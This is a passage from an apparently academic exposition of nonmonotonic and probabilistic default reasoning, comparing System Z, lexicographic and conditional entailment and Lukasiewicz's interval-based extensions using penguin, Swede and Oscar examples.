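| Penguin, flies, no legs | penguin ⇒ ¬fly, bird ⇒ legs | 2 | 1, 1 |

**Step 4 is to draw the conclusions.** A ⇒ B follows if B is true in all the lowest-ranked worlds where A is true. In the lowest-ranked bird world, which has rank 0, the bird flies and has legs. In the two lowest-ranked penguin worlds, which have rank 1, the penguin does not fly. Adding the proposition "red" splits each world into a red and a non-red version with the same rank, so red birds fly and red penguins do not.

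However, the penguin has legs in only one of the two lowest-ranked penguin worlds, so System Z draws no conclusion about whether penguins have legs. A world's rank depends only on its most serious violation, so a world that already violates bird ⇒ fly keeps the same rank if it also violates bird ⇒ legs.

Lehmann and Magidor reached the same conclusions by a different method, which they called rational closure. They imagined two people who accept the same defaults but draw different conclusions from them. The first can object that the second accepts a default that the first does not. The second can reply that the first also accepts an extra default, and that it concerns a more normal situation. The rational closure is the set of conclusions that wins this argument against every rival set, and every finite list of defaults has one. *Rational Inference in Formal Concept Analysis* (2025) describes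 System Z as an independent discovery of rational closure, and *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (2026) encodes rational closure as a logic program.

### Lexicographic entailment

Lehmann and Magidor thought that a reasonable system should accept everything in the rational closure but might accept more. In *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* (1995), Lehmann proposed a system that accepts more, and it meets their requirement except in how it treats conditions that have no rank. According to *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*, Benferhat and colleagues had independently proposed the same construction in 1993.

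Lexicographic entailment uses the ranks of the defaults from System Z but compares worlds by counting the defaults they violate at each rank. The world with fewer violations at the highest rank is more normal. If two worlds tie, the comparison moves to the next rank down, and so on, much as alphabetical order compares words letter by letter. As before, A ⇒ B follows if B is true in all the most normal worlds where A is true.

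In the last column of the table, the flightless penguin with legs has the counts 0, 1, and the one without legs has 0, 2. The first is the most normal penguin world, so penguins do not fly but do have legs. The flying penguin with legs also violates only one default, but it is less normal because that default has rank 1, and one violation at a higher rank outweighs any number at lower ranks.

*A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) explains the effect through inheritance. A class inherits as many default properties of wider classes as possible, and more specific properties take precedence.

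### Conditional entailment

In Hector Geffner's conditional entailment, a conclusion follows only if it holds under every priority ordering of the defaults that respects the conflicts among them.

A set of defaults conflicts with a default d if it does not tolerate d. A priority ordering is admissible if every set that conflicts with d contains at least one default with lower priority than d. The ordering can leave some pairs of defaults unranked.

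Given such an ordering, a world v is better than a world w if they violate different defaults and, for every default that v violates and w does not, w violates a higher-priority default that v does not. A ⇒ B follows if, under every admissible ordering, B is true in every A world for which there is no better A world.

In the penguin example, bird ⇒ fly on its own conflicts with penguin ⇒ ¬fly, so every admissible ordering gives bird ⇒ fly the lower priority. The flightless penguin with legs then beats each of the other three penguin worlds:

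- The flightless penguin without legs violates the same default and one more.
- Both flying penguins violate penguin ⇒ ¬fly, which has higher priority than the only default that the flightless penguin with legs violates.

So penguins have legs and do not fly, as under lexicographic entailment.

### Five test problems

Researchers compare such systems on a few small examples. Lukasiewicz used five problems to test versions with probability intervals, described in the next section. The problems without their numbers are as follows.

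**Irrelevance.** Birds normally fly. Do red birds? The system should ignore the colour, since no rule mentions it.

**Specificity.** Birds normally fly, but penguins normally do not. The system should conclude that penguins do not fly.

**Inheritance blocking.** Penguins are exceptional because they do not fly. They should still inherit legs from birds.

The **drowning problem** appears when yellow ⇒ easy to see replaces bird ⇒ legs. A yellow penguin should be easy to see, because being a penguin has nothing to do with visibility. In System Z, every yellow flightless penguin already has rank 1 for violating bird ⇒ fly, and being hard to see does not raise that rank. System Z therefore stops applying the default about yellow things to penguins, along with the one about flying. Lexicographic entailment counts the extra violation, so it concludes that the penguin is easy to see. Conditional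 entailment reaches the same conclusion because a hard-to-see penguin violates every default that an easy-to-see one does, plus one more, and is therefore less preferred under every ordering.

**Ambiguity.** Suppose that birds normally fly, things with metal wings normally fly, and penguins normally do not. Oscar is a penguin with metal wings. The rules for penguins and for things with metal wings conflict, and neither class contains the other, so the system should draw no conclusion about whether he flies.

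Under both System Z and lexicographic entailment, it follows that Oscar does not fly. Both give penguin ⇒ ¬fly rank 1 because it conflicts with bird ⇒ fly, and this rank also places it above the default about metal wings, which had no part in that conflict. Conditional entailment requires only that penguin ⇒ ¬fly outrank bird ⇒ fly. Some admissible orderings put the default about metal wings at the top and others put the one about penguins there, so it does not follow that Oscar flies or that he doesn't.

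| Test | System P | System Z | Lexicographic | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevance | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Specificity | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Inheritance blocking | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Drowning | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Ambiguity | passes | fails | fails | passes |

System P passes the last test only because it draws so few conclusions. System Z and lexicographic entailment fail only when defaults of different ranks conflict. In the Nixon diamond, the defaults about Quakers and Republicans both have rank 0, so neither system draws a conclusion about whether a Republican Quaker is a pacifist.

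Many authors also use "drowning" for inheritance blocking. The problem reappears when researchers extend rational closure to new settings. *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (2026) studies a logic in which statements hold from particular standpoints. In its example, a narrower standpoint differs from a wider one on a single claim, and under rational closure it then fails to inherit an unrelated claim. Lexicographic closure again avoids the problem.

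### Should exceptional classes inherit?

The table treats inheritance blocking as a failure, but Lehmann and Magidor at first defended it. Suppose that Swedes are normally tall and normally blond, and that Jon is a short Swede. Rational closure draws no conclusion about his hair. They thought this was right because of what a later correction would require. If short Swedes turn out to be mostly blond, or mostly dark, we can add a default that says so. But suppose that we had inferred that they are normally blond, and then found that only half of them are. No default could cancel the inference, since "short Swedes are normally not blond" would be false as well. (A probability interval can express "half of them", which is an advantage of rules with numbers.)

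Lehmann later distinguished two meanings of a default. "Birds fly" can mean that *typical* birds fly. Under this reading, rational closure is correct, because Jon, a short Swede, is not a typical Swede and defaults about typical Swedes do not apply to him. "Birds fly" can also mean that we should *presume* that any bird flies unless we have evidence to the contrary. Under this reading, lexicographic entailment is correct, because Jon's height is no evidence about his hair and we should presume that he is blond.

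On the second reading, however, the wording of the defaults matters. Lexicographic entailment implies that Jon is blond if the list contains the two defaults Swede ⇒ tall and Swede ⇒ blond. If the list contains the single default Swede ⇒ tall∧blond, Jon violates it whatever his hair colour, so nothing follows about that colour. The two versions are equivalent in System P, and rational closure gives the same answer for both.

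Adding a default that already follows from the others can remove a conclusion. Suppose that Ann is normally at work and so is Bob. If we learn that Ann is absent, we still presume that Bob is at work. The two defaults imply that Ann and Bob are normally both at work or both absent. If we add this as a third default and then learn that Ann is absent, Bob's presence violates the third default and his absence violates the second. Both possibilities now violate the same number of defaults, so we can no longer conclude that Bob is at work. Lehmann concedes that this sensitivity is probably a drawback, but he considers it unavoidable if defaults are presumptions.

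### Is Rational Monotonicity justified?

Kraus and colleagues support Rational Monotonicity with another example. Suppose we expect a party to be great, but do not expect it to be great if Peter comes. Then, they argue, we must expect Peter not to come.

Lehmann describes a kind of rule that does not fit this pattern. Suppose our rule is to expect a committee to meet unless we know that its chair is ill. If we learn that the chair is ill, we no longer expect a meeting. By Rational Monotonicity, we must therefore have expected the chair not to be ill, but the rule gives no reason to expect that. Many logic programs use rules of this form. Lehmann concluded that these rules are incompatible with Rational Monotonicity and did without them, but one could equally keep them and reject Rational Monotonicity.

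Probability helps to explain the disagreement. Suppose that the committee fails to meet at most 1% of the time overall, but half the time when the chair is ill. The chair can then be ill at most 2% of the time, so anyone whose beliefs form a single probability distribution is committed to thinking that the chair is probably well. Lehmann and Magidor proved, more generally, that the systems that obey System P and Rational Monotonicity are exactly those obtained by reading "normally" as "with a probability infinitely close to 1" in a single distribution, provided that distributions may contain infinitely small numbers.

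This is a good argument for someone who has such a distribution. But someone who accepts a few defaults, and is unwilling to choose among all the distributions that fit them, is entitled only to what these distributions have in common. That is System P, which is weak for the same reason as logical entailment. (The philosopher John Pollock objected to a similar principle for conditionals of the form "if it were the case that …". Lehmann and Magidor reply that his objections do not carry over to defaults.)

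### Is it right to count violations?

Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cara are each normally at work. We learn that exactly one of Ann and Cara is there today. Bob is presumably there too, since nothing suggests otherwise. Then we learn that exactly one of Bob and Cara is there. There are now two possibilities:

- Ann and Bob are at work, and Cara is absent.
- Cara is at work, and Ann and Bob are absent.

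David Poole, who developed another system of default reasoning, prefers one world to another only if its violations are a proper subset of the other's. Neither {Cara} nor {Ann, Bob} is a subset of the other, so he would draw no conclusion about who is absent, and we would have to stop presuming that Bob is at work. This breaks Rational Monotonicity, because the second piece of news contradicted nothing we expected. Conditional entailment breaks it in the same way, since it does not require any of the three defaults to outrank another. Lehmann instead counts the absences and treats one as more normal than two, so he concludes that Cara is absent.

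Counting is reasonable if the absences are independent and about equally rare. If each person is absent with a small probability ε, one absence has probability of about ε and two have a probability of about ε². But if Ann and Bob take the same train, one delay would explain both absences. And if Cara has not missed a day in twenty years, her absence may be less likely than Ann and Bob both being absent. The defaults contain no information about shared causes or how rare each absence is. Giving them weights is one way to supply some of it. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025) mentions rational and lexicographic closure as possible ways to rank the solutions of a logic program, but develops its method for weighted defaults.

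## Default entailment for conditional constraints

Constraining entailment handles numerical probabilities but cannot resolve conflicts between premises. In papers from 2000 to 2002, Lukasiewicz combined it with System Z, lexicographic entailment and conditional entailment, which resolve such conflicts but do not use probabilities. His systems add the facts about Tweety to the premises as certainties, as constraining entailment does. If this produces a contradiction, they drop premises according to the specificity of the rules.

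### Strict and defeasible constraints

A probabilistic default theory has two parts. P is a finite set of strict conditional constraints, which never give way. D is a finite set of defeasible constraints, or defaults, which may do so. Lukasiewicz marks a default with a double bar, as in (ψ‖φ)[l,u]. The bird theory is:

- **P:** (bird|penguin)[1,1]
- **D:** (legs‖bird)[0.95,1], (fly‖bird)[0.9,0.95], (fly‖penguin)[0,0.05]

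Evidence about a particular individual is separate from the theory. "Tweety is a penguin" becomes (penguin|⊤)[1,1]. Evidence can also be uncertain, as in (penguin|⊤)[0.9,1].

A constraint with a double bar is true in the same probabilistic interpretations as its single-bar counterpart. For example, an interpretation satisfies (fly‖bird)[0.9,0.95] exactly when it satisfies (fly|bird)[0.9,0.95]. The double bar changes how the systems use the constraint. When they work out priorities, a default means "generally, if φ is true, the probability of ψ is between l and u". When they draw conclusions, it is an ordinary statement about the conditional probability of ψ given φ.

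In the 2000 paper, whoever writes the theory chooses which constraints are strict. In the 2001 paper on logic programming, Lukasiewicz instead uses a fixed rule that puts constraints with the interval [1,1] or [0,0] in P and all others in D.

### Ranking the defaults

As in System Z, the ranking depends on which defaults tolerate which others, but with probabilistic interpretations in place of worlds. An interpretation Pr *verifies* (ψ‖φ)[l,u] if Pr(φ) = 1 and Pr(ψ) lies between l and u. A set of defaults *tolerates* a default d if some interpretation satisfies P and every default in the set, and verifies d. Otherwise, the set conflicts with d.

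The requirement that Pr(φ) = 1 exposes the conflict about penguins. If a positive probability were enough, the full set D would tolerate the default about penguins, because an interpretation can satisfy the whole theory by putting 5% of its weight on flightless penguins with legs and 95% on other birds that fly and have legs. No interpretation that puts all its weight on penguins satisfies the theory, which is why constraining entailment gave the empty interval.

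The ordered partition then comes from the same repeated test as before:

1. An interpretation in which Tweety is certainly a bird and certainly not a penguin, has legs with probability 0.97 and flies with probability 0.92 satisfies the whole theory. It verifies both defaults about birds, so they get rank 0.
2. Only (fly‖penguin)[0,0.05] is left. Any interpretation in which Tweety is certainly a flightless penguin verifies it, so it gets rank 1.

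A theory is inconsistent if this procedure cannot continue but defaults remain. For example, (fly‖bird)[0.9,1] and (fly‖bird)[0,0.1] make a theory inconsistent, although as plain constraints they would only imply that birds have probability zero. A default about an impossible class has the same effect, because no interpretation can verify it. Making "between 90% and 95% of birds fly" strict would also make the bird theory inconsistent, because the constraint could then never be overridden and no interpretation could verify the default about penguins.

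### Ranking whole distributions

System Z ranks worlds. Lukasiewicz ranks entire probability distributions over worlds, because a constraint such as "at least 95%" is true or false of a distribution and not of a single world. Let z(d) be the rank of the default d. The rank κ of an interpretation Pr is:

- infinite, if Pr violates a strict constraint
- 0, if Pr satisfies all of P and D
- 1 plus the highest z(d) among the defaults that Pr violates, otherwise.

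Suppose the evidence is that Tweety is a penguin. We then consider only interpretations with Pr(penguin) = 1, and only the probabilities they assign to flying and having legs matter for the bird theory. The table gives four examples.

| | Pr(fly) | Pr(legs) | Defaults it violates | Rank κ | Violations at rank 1, rank 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.02 | 0.98 | birds fly | 1 | 0, 1 |
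| B | 0.02 | 0.3 | birds fly, birds have legs | 1 | 0, 2 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.98 | penguins rarely fly | 2 | 1, 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.98 | birds fly, penguins rarely fly | 2 | 1, 1 |

No single world corresponds to interpretation D. In any world, a penguin either flies or doesn't, so the penguin satisfies one of the two rules about flying. A probability distribution can violate both rules by giving flight an intermediate probability.

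Each system selects the best interpretations that satisfy P and the evidence. A statement follows if it is true in all of them, and the tight interval for ψ runs from the lowest to the highest probability of ψ among them.

**z-entailment** selects the interpretations with the lowest rank κ. For Tweety the penguin, the lowest possible rank is 1, and an interpretation has this rank exactly when it satisfies (fly‖penguin)[0,0.05]. Both A and B satisfy it. The interval for flying is therefore [0, 0.05], and the interval for having legs is [0, 1].

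**Lexicographic entailment** compares interpretations by the number of defaults they violate at each rank, starting with the highest, as it did for worlds. A is preferable to B, C and D. The best interpretations violate only the default that birds fly, so they all satisfy (legs‖bird)[0.95,1], and the interval for legs is [0.95, 1].

**Conditional entailment** uses admissible priority orderings, defined as before but with the new notion of conflict. It compares interpretations as it compared worlds, and selects every interpretation that is unbeaten under at least one admissible ordering.

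In the bird theory, every admissible ordering again puts (fly‖bird)[0.9,0.95] below the default about penguins. A is therefore preferable to B, C and D, and the interval for legs is [0.95, 1].

Lukasiewicz's 2001 paper also mistakenly gives [0.95, 1] for penguins' legs under z-entailment. The algorithm in the same paper adds whole ranks of defaults to the evidence, starting from the highest, and stops at the first rank that causes a contradiction. Here it adds the default about penguins but neither default about birds, so the result is [0, 1]. The table in the 2000 paper gives [0, 1], as does a 2003 report in which Lukasiewicz asks the same question about ostriches.

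### Results on the test problems

The next table gives the tight intervals for the standard test problems, with conditioning (logical entailment) and constraining for comparison. The "Penguin, legs only" problem omits the premises about flying.

| Evidence and question | Conditioning | Constraining | z | Lexicographic | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow bird: legs? | [0, 1] | [0.95, 1] | [0.95, 1] | [0.95, 1] | [0.95, 1] |
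| Penguin, legs only: legs? | [0, 1] | [0.95, 1] | [0.95, 1] | [0.95, 1] | [0.95, 1] |
| Penguin: flies? | [0, 0.05] | empty | [0, 0.05] | [0, 0.05] | [0, 0.05] |
| Penguin: legs? | [0, 1] | empty | [0, 1] | [0.95, 1] | [0.95, 1] |
| Yellow penguin: easy to see? | [0, 1] | empty | [0, 1] | [0.95, 1] | [0.95, 1] |
| Magpie: chirps? | [0, 0.99] | [0.7, 0.8] | [0.7, 0.8] | [0.7, 0.8] | [0.7, 0.8] |
| Penguin with metal wings: flies? | [0, 1] | empty | [0, 0.05] | [0, 0.05] | [0, 1] |
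| Bird ≥ 0.9, penguin ≥ 0.1: flies? | undefined | [0.855, 0.905] | [0.855, 0.905] | [0.855, 0.905] | [0.855, 0.905] |
| Bird ≥ 0.9, penguin ≥ 0.9: flies? | undefined | empty | [0, 0.145] | [0, 0.145] | [0, 0.145] |

The three default systems never give an empty interval here, and they pass and fail the same tests as the versions without numbers.

The example of Oscar, a penguin with metal wings, shows how conditional entailment differs from the other notions of default entailment. The theory contains the defaults (fly‖metal wings)[0.95,1], (fly‖bird)[0.95,1] and (fly‖penguin)[0,0.05]. Given the evidence, an interpretation can satisfy the first two or the third, but not all three. z-entailment and lexicographic entailment keep the penguin default because it has a higher rank, even though it conflicts with the other two. Under conditional entailment, some admissible orderings favour the metal-wings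 default, so that Oscar flies with a probability of at least 0.95, while others give a probability of at most 0.05.

The resulting interval, [0, 1], is less informative than the full conclusion. No unbeaten interpretation gives Oscar a 0.5 probability of flying, since that would violate all three defaults. Conditional entailment therefore supports the statement "Oscar flies with probability at most 0.05, or with probability at least 0.95", but a single interval that contains both ranges must also contain the gap between them.

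The same thing happens with Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Suppose the theory has two defaults, that the probability of heart disease is exactly 0.15 for people with high cholesterol and exactly 0.09 for heavy smokers. Both have rank 0, and they cannot both hold for Fred. z-entailment drops them both and gives [0, 1]. Lexicographic and conditional entailment each keep one default or the other, which gives [0.09, 0.15], the range that Thorn considered reasonable when there are no other relevant frequencies. But this range rules out the possibility that the two risk factors reinforce each other, as they do in Pollock's formula, which gave Fred a risk of 0.25 if 5% of the general population get heart disease.

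### Uncertain evidence

The last two rows of the table concern uncertain evidence. Conditioning is undefined there because it requires a definite fact.

In the first of these rows, Tweety is a bird with probability at least 0.9 and a penguin with probability at least 0.1. Nothing has to give way, so the interval for flying is [0.855, 0.905], the one that constraining entailment already gave. (Lukasiewicz's table rounds this to [0.86, 0.91], which cuts off a little at the lower end.)

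In the second case, both probabilities are at least 0.9. Flightless penguins would have at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 of the weight, but the default about birds allows flightless birds at most 0.1. All three systems keep the default about penguins and drop the one about birds. Tweety is then flightless with probability at least 0.855, so she flies with probability at most 1 − 0.855 = 0.145, which Lukasiewicz rounds to 0.15. There is no lower limit, because nothing left in the theory requires any bird to fly.

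This last point is a weakness. Suppose Tweety is certainly a bird, and a fair coin toss determined whether the zoo chose a penguin or some other bird. The interval for flying would be [0, 0.05] if we knew she was a penguin and [0.9, 0.95] if we knew she was another kind of bird. Averaging the two cases gives [0.45, 0.5]. But all three systems give [0, 0.525], because they drop the default about birds even for the half of the probability that is not on penguins.

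One can repair this by adding a default that birds other than penguins fly with a probability between 0.9 and 0.95. Lexicographic and conditional entailment then give [0.45, 0.5], but z-entailment still gives [0, 0.525] because the new default has rank 0 and is discarded with the other defaults of that rank. The new default already followed from the original theory in all three systems, so ideally adding it would not change the results.

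### What holds in general

Lukasiewicz proved two theorems that connect his systems with older ones.

Each system generalises its counterpart without numbers, in that the two have exactly the same certain conclusions when every constraint in the theory and the evidence has the interval [1,1]. With these intervals, an interpretation violates a default if it gives any weight to a world that violates that default, so the best interpretations give weight only to the best worlds.

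If some interpretation satisfies P, D and the evidence together, all three systems give the same conclusions as constraining entailment. Such an interpretation has rank 0, satisfies the maximum number of defaults at every rank, and is preferred to any interpretation with violations under every priority ordering. The best interpretations are therefore exactly those that satisfy P, D and the evidence, which are the ones used in constraining entailment.

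By the agreement theorem, inheritance in these systems comes entirely from constraining, and the ranks and orderings only determine what to withdraw. Anyone who objects to inheritance must therefore object to the constraining step, as Jürg Kohlas did in the open review of the 2000 paper. He preferred the interval [0, 1] for the probability that a penguin has legs, and argued that any narrower interval amounts to assuming that being a penguin is independent of having legs. He asked whether we really want such a strong assumption. Lukasiewicz answered "Yes!" and appealed to Reichenbach's advice on reference classes.

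When there is a conflict, lexicographic entailment is the strongest of the three systems. Lukasiewicz's 2003 report proves that it supports every conclusion that z-entailment does. It also supports every conclusion of conditional entailment, at least for theories that have a consistent ranking, because the ranks give an admissible priority ordering under which no interpretation is preferred to a lexicographically best one. Neither z-entailment nor conditional entailment supports every conclusion of the other. z-entailment gives the wider interval for penguins' legs, while conditional entailment gives the wider interval for Oscar.

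According to the 2002 journal version of the paper, in which Lukasiewicz extended the analysis, all three systems satisfy the postulates of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in versions adapted to intervals. The 2001 paper spells them out for z-entailment and lexicographic entailment. Reflexivity, Left Logical Equivalence and Right Weakening carry over almost unchanged. The other three have conditions that are easy to miss:

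- **Cautious Monotonicity.** If the evidence makes a further fact *certain*, we can add that fact to the evidence without losing any conclusion. A probability of 0.95 is not enough.
- **Cut.** If the evidence makes a further fact certain, any conclusion that follows from the evidence and that fact together follows from the evidence alone.
- **Or.** If an interval follows when ε is certain, and also when ε′ is certain, it follows from the statement "ε is certain or ε′ is certain".

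The last of these does not cover the more natural case where we are certain that "ε or ε′" is true. Suppose that at least 90% of a music club's singers can read music, and so can at least 90% of its pianists. If we are certain that Ann sings, or certain that she plays the piano, the probability that she can read music is in [0.9, 1]. But the club may have nine members who sing, play the piano and read music, one who only sings, and one who only plays the piano, where neither of the last two reads music. Both premises are then true, yet only 9/11 of the members, about 82%, read music. If we know only that Ann sings or plays, the interval is [9/11, 1] in all three systems.

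Two further properties hold in all three systems. **Irrelevance** means that adding a fact to the evidence doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows if the fact shares no basic propositions with the theory, the earlier evidence or the conclusion. For example, the conclusion that birds have legs also holds for yellow birds. **Direct Inference** means that a theory supports its own constraints, so given only that Tweety is a penguin, she flies with probability at most 0.05. In the two systems that use ranks, Direct Inference follows from the ranking. A default gets rank j because some interpretation verifies it while satisfying every default of rank j or higher. Given the default's condition as evidence, the best interpretations therefore violate only defaults of rank lower than j.

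### Rational Monotonicity with numbers

z-entailment and lexicographic entailment also satisfy Rational Monotonicity, but conditional entailment does not. The counterexample with Ann, Bob and Cara from the previous section still applies, since a theory with only [1,1] intervals reproduces the older system.

With intervals, Rational Monotonicity guarantees less than one might expect. It lets us keep a conclusion after learning a new fact unless the earlier evidence already implied that the new fact was *not certain*. In the bird theory, a bird flies with probability at most 0.95, which implies that flight is not certain, so Rational Monotonicity does not guarantee that our conclusions about a bird still hold after we see it fly.

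z-entailment does lose a conclusion in this case. If the evidence is that Tweety is a bird and flies, the probability of flying is 1, which violates (fly‖bird)[0.9,0.95] at its upper limit. z-entailment gives up everything at rank 0, and the interval for whether Tweety has legs goes from [0.95, 1] to [0, 1]. The same happens if we learn that she does not fly. So under z-entailment every bird whose ability to fly we know is an exceptional bird, including the perfectly ordinary ones. Lexicographic and conditional entailment drop only the default about flying, and keep [0.95, 1] for legs.

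The upper limit causes the problem. It makes sense for the proportion of birds that fly, but the systems also apply it to a single bird that we have seen flying. If the default were "at least 0.9", a flying bird would satisfy it and z-entailment would also give [0.95, 1]. This is a reason to leave unnecessary upper limits out of such theories.

### Stating the same rule twice

Lexicographic entailment counts satisfied defaults, so its conclusions depend on how the author divides information among defaults. For example, we could add a third default to the theory about Fred, that people with high cholesterol avoid heart disease with probability exactly 0.85. This restates the first default, but a risk of 0.15 now satisfies two defaults and a risk of 0.09 only one, so the interval shrinks from [0.09, 0.15] to exactly 0.15. Restating the default about smokers instead would have given exactly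 0.09.

A theory with weaker premises can support stronger conclusions. The premise that at least 90% of Swedes are both tall and blond implies that at least 90% are tall and at least 90% are blond. These two statements do not imply the original premise, since the share who are both could be as low as 80%. Yet for the probability that Jon, the short Swede, is blond, the combined default gives only [0, 1], while the two weaker defaults give [0.9, 1] under lexicographic and conditional entailment.

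One of several possible replies builds on Lehmann's view that presumptions are bound to be sensitive to wording, and treats the way we divide a theory into defaults as information. Separate defaults about Swedes' height and hair colour express that either can fail without the other, while one combined default does not. This is a reasonable account of Jon's case, but it does not help with Fred's, where the extra default adds no information.

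For Fred, one could remove duplicate defaults before counting. That is easy when one default restates another, but harder when several partly overlap or when three come from the same survey. Conditional entailment gives [0.09, 0.15] however often either default appears, because some admissible ordering always ranks the other one higher. It avoids counting but does not satisfy Rational Monotonicity, and it still treats the two theories about Swedes differently. Under z-entailment, the wording makes no difference in either case, but only because no conclusion follows.

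### Small changes in the numbers

Another objection is that a small change in a premise can greatly widen the inferred interval. Suppose, as before, that between 90% and 95% of birds fly, and that at most 90% of penguins do. If Tweety is a penguin, the two defaults are just compatible. By the agreement theorem, all three systems apply both, and the probability that Tweety flies is exactly 0.9. If the limit for penguins is 89% instead, the defaults conflict, the one about penguins overrides the one about birds, and the interval becomes [0, 0.89].

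A change of one percentage point replaces an exact answer with an interval that covers most of the range and excludes the old answer. Under z-entailment, the change also widens the interval for having legs from [0.95, 1] to [0, 1]. The exact answer was hard to believe anyway, because a report that *at most* 90% of penguins fly gives little reason to think that exactly 90% do.

Small changes in the evidence can have the same effect. In the example where Tweety is a bird with probability at least 0.9 and a penguin with probability at least 0.1, the interval for flying narrows as the penguin bound rises. When that bound reaches 2/19, or about 0.105, Tweety flies with probability exactly 0.9. Any further increase creates a conflict, and the lower limit for flying drops from 0.9 to 0.

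The ranking depends only on whether defaults conflict. Salem Benferhat asked in the open review how the numbers affect the partition. Lukasiewicz replied with an example in which "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly", with the intervals [1,1] and [0,0], have different ranks. When he relaxed the intervals to [0.5,1] and [0,0.5], the defaults became compatible and all had the same rank. He thought that changing the intervals could create or remove a priority between two defaults, but not reverse it.

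One reply is that logical entailment also has such thresholds. *Towards Statistical Reasoning in Description Logics over Finite Domains (Full Version)* (Peñaloza and Potyka, 2017) gives an example in which between 1% and 3% of patients have flu, and between 90% and 95% of those have a fever. At least 0.9% of all patients then have a fever, so adding the premise that at most 0.5% do makes the premises inconsistent. With a limit of 0.9% instead, the premises would be consistent and the share with a fever would be exactly 0.9%, but with a limit of 0.89% they are inconsistent and the interval is empty. Dropping a default is a milder response to a contradiction than this. But the comparison only partly answers the objection, because the empty interval shows that something is wrong with the premises, whereas [0, 0.89] looks like any other answer.

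A different reply is to change how the systems resolve conflicts. Benferhat asked why they discard a conflicting default entirely instead of widening its interval just enough to remove the conflict. Lukasiewicz agreed that this was possible and described two versions. His example was a theory in which birds fly with probability at least 0.95 and penguins fly with probability at most 0.05. If both intervals widen equally, penguins fly with probability exactly 0.5. If the default about penguins stays fixed and the one about birds holds "as much as possible", penguins fly with probability exactly 0.05.

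Applied to the present example, where birds fly with a probability between 0.9 and 0.95, the three methods give these answers for different limits on penguins:

| Penguins fly with probability at most | Drop the default about birds | Widen both equally | Widen only the default about birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.92 | [0.9, 0.92] | [0.9, 0.92] | [0.9, 0.92] |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.89 | [0, 0.89] | 0.895 | 0.89 |
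| 0.05 | [0, 0.05] | 0.475 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of widening remove the jump. Other researchers have developed the idea systematically. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) measures how far the numbers in a set of constraints must change before some interpretation satisfies them all, and proves that this measure is continuous. If Tweety is certainly a penguin, reconciling 0.9 with 0.89 takes a shift of 0.01 in one limit, while reconciling 0.9 with 0.05 takes a shift of 0.85. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with Inconsistent Beliefs Using Inconsistency Measures*, Potyka and Thimm use such measures to find the distributions that come closest to satisfying inconsistent premises, and draw conclusions from those distributions.

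The last row of the table shows a drawback of continuity. Widening both intervals equally ignores specificity, so it gives penguins almost an even chance of flying even though the theory has a separate bound for penguins. Widening only the default about birds respects specificity, but it turns "at most 5% of penguins fly" into "exactly 5% do", because it pulls every exceptional class as close to the general rule as that class's own interval allows. If penguins are a real exception, the figure for birds in general is no evidence that as many as 5% of penguins fly, so it is better to drop the default and conclude [0, 0.05].

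At 0.89 the case for dropping the default is much weaker, since penguins would hardly be exceptional. It could be reasonable to widen the interval when the gap is small and drop the default when it is large, but that needs another threshold, and the answer would jump there instead. Giving birds a wider interval, such as [0.85, 0.95], also only moves the jump, to 0.85.

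## How much is inherited: from coherence to full inheritance

In the default systems of the previous section, subclasses inherit every probability until there is a conflict. Under logical entailment, they inherit only certainties. This is usually too little to be useful, but it can also be too much, because no subclass can be an exception to a certainty.

Suppose that all penguins are birds, and take these premises:

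- (legs|bird)[1,1]
- (fly|bird)[1,1]
- (fly|penguin)[0,0.05]

Someone might write the first two premises to express "birds have legs" and "birds fly", without thinking about exceptions. Under logical entailment, penguins then inherit flight with certainty, which fits the third premise only if Pr(penguin) = 0. The premises are still consistent, since all the birds may be swallows. But the tight interval for every question about penguins, including whether they have legs, is the empty interval [1,0].

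One remedy is to define conditional probabilities directly, so that they still apply to penguins even if penguins have probability zero. Another is to keep the usual ratio definition and withdraw any certainty that causes a conflict.

### Bets with a refund

De Finetti treated a probability as a price. Biazzo, Gilio and colleagues (2001), in *Probabilistic Logic under Coherence, Model-Theoretic Probabilistic Logic, and Default Reasoning*, describe how this works for a conditional probability. Suppose someone gives "Tweety flies" a probability of 0.9 given that Tweety is a bird. They should then be willing to buy or sell, for 0.9, a ticket with these terms:

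- If Tweety is a bird and flies, the ticket pays 1, so the buyer gains 0.1.
- If Tweety is a bird and does not fly, it pays nothing, so the buyer loses 0.9.
- If Tweety is not a bird, the seller refunds the price, and nobody gains or loses.

Suppose the same person also prices "Tweety does not fly" at 0.2 given that she is a bird. Buying both tickets costs 1.1. If Tweety is a bird, exactly one ticket pays 1, so the buyer loses 0.1 whether or not she flies, which makes the prices incoherent.

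Prices are coherent if no combination of bets, bought or sold in any amounts, is certain to lose money. Worlds in which the seller refunds every ticket do not count. The formal definition, which *Probability propagation rules for Aristotelian syllogisms* (2020) also uses, requires the smallest total gain in the remaining worlds to be at most 0 and the largest to be at least 0, for every finite set of tickets and every choice of stakes.

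It matters that this holds for *every* set of tickets. Suppose someone prices "flies" at 1 for birds and at 0.05 for penguins, and "does not fly" at 0.8 for penguins. The two penguin tickets together cost 0.85 and pay 1, so anyone who sells both loses 0.15 if Tweety is a penguin. If we add the ticket on birds, a flying swallow brings no gain or loss, which hides the problem, so we have to consider the penguin tickets alone.

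Logical entailment is more lenient, because under the zero clause all such premises can be true together if their conditions have probability zero.

### Conditioning on events of probability zero

The price of a refundable ticket does not depend on how likely the condition is. Biazzo and colleagues therefore treat conditional probability as basic rather than defining it as a ratio. The probability of ψ given φ makes sense even if φ has probability zero, because it concerns only what happens if φ is true.

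Some conditional probabilities of this kind are natural. If a spinning pointer can stop anywhere on a circle, the probability that it stops at either of two marked points is zero. Yet if it does stop at one of them, we may well think each equally likely, even though the ratio definition gives 0/0.

With finitely many worlds, a coherent set of conditional probabilities behaves like a series of ordinary distributions. To find a probability given φ, we use the first distribution in which φ has positive probability. This table gives a series for the penguin premises:

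| World | First distribution | Second distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
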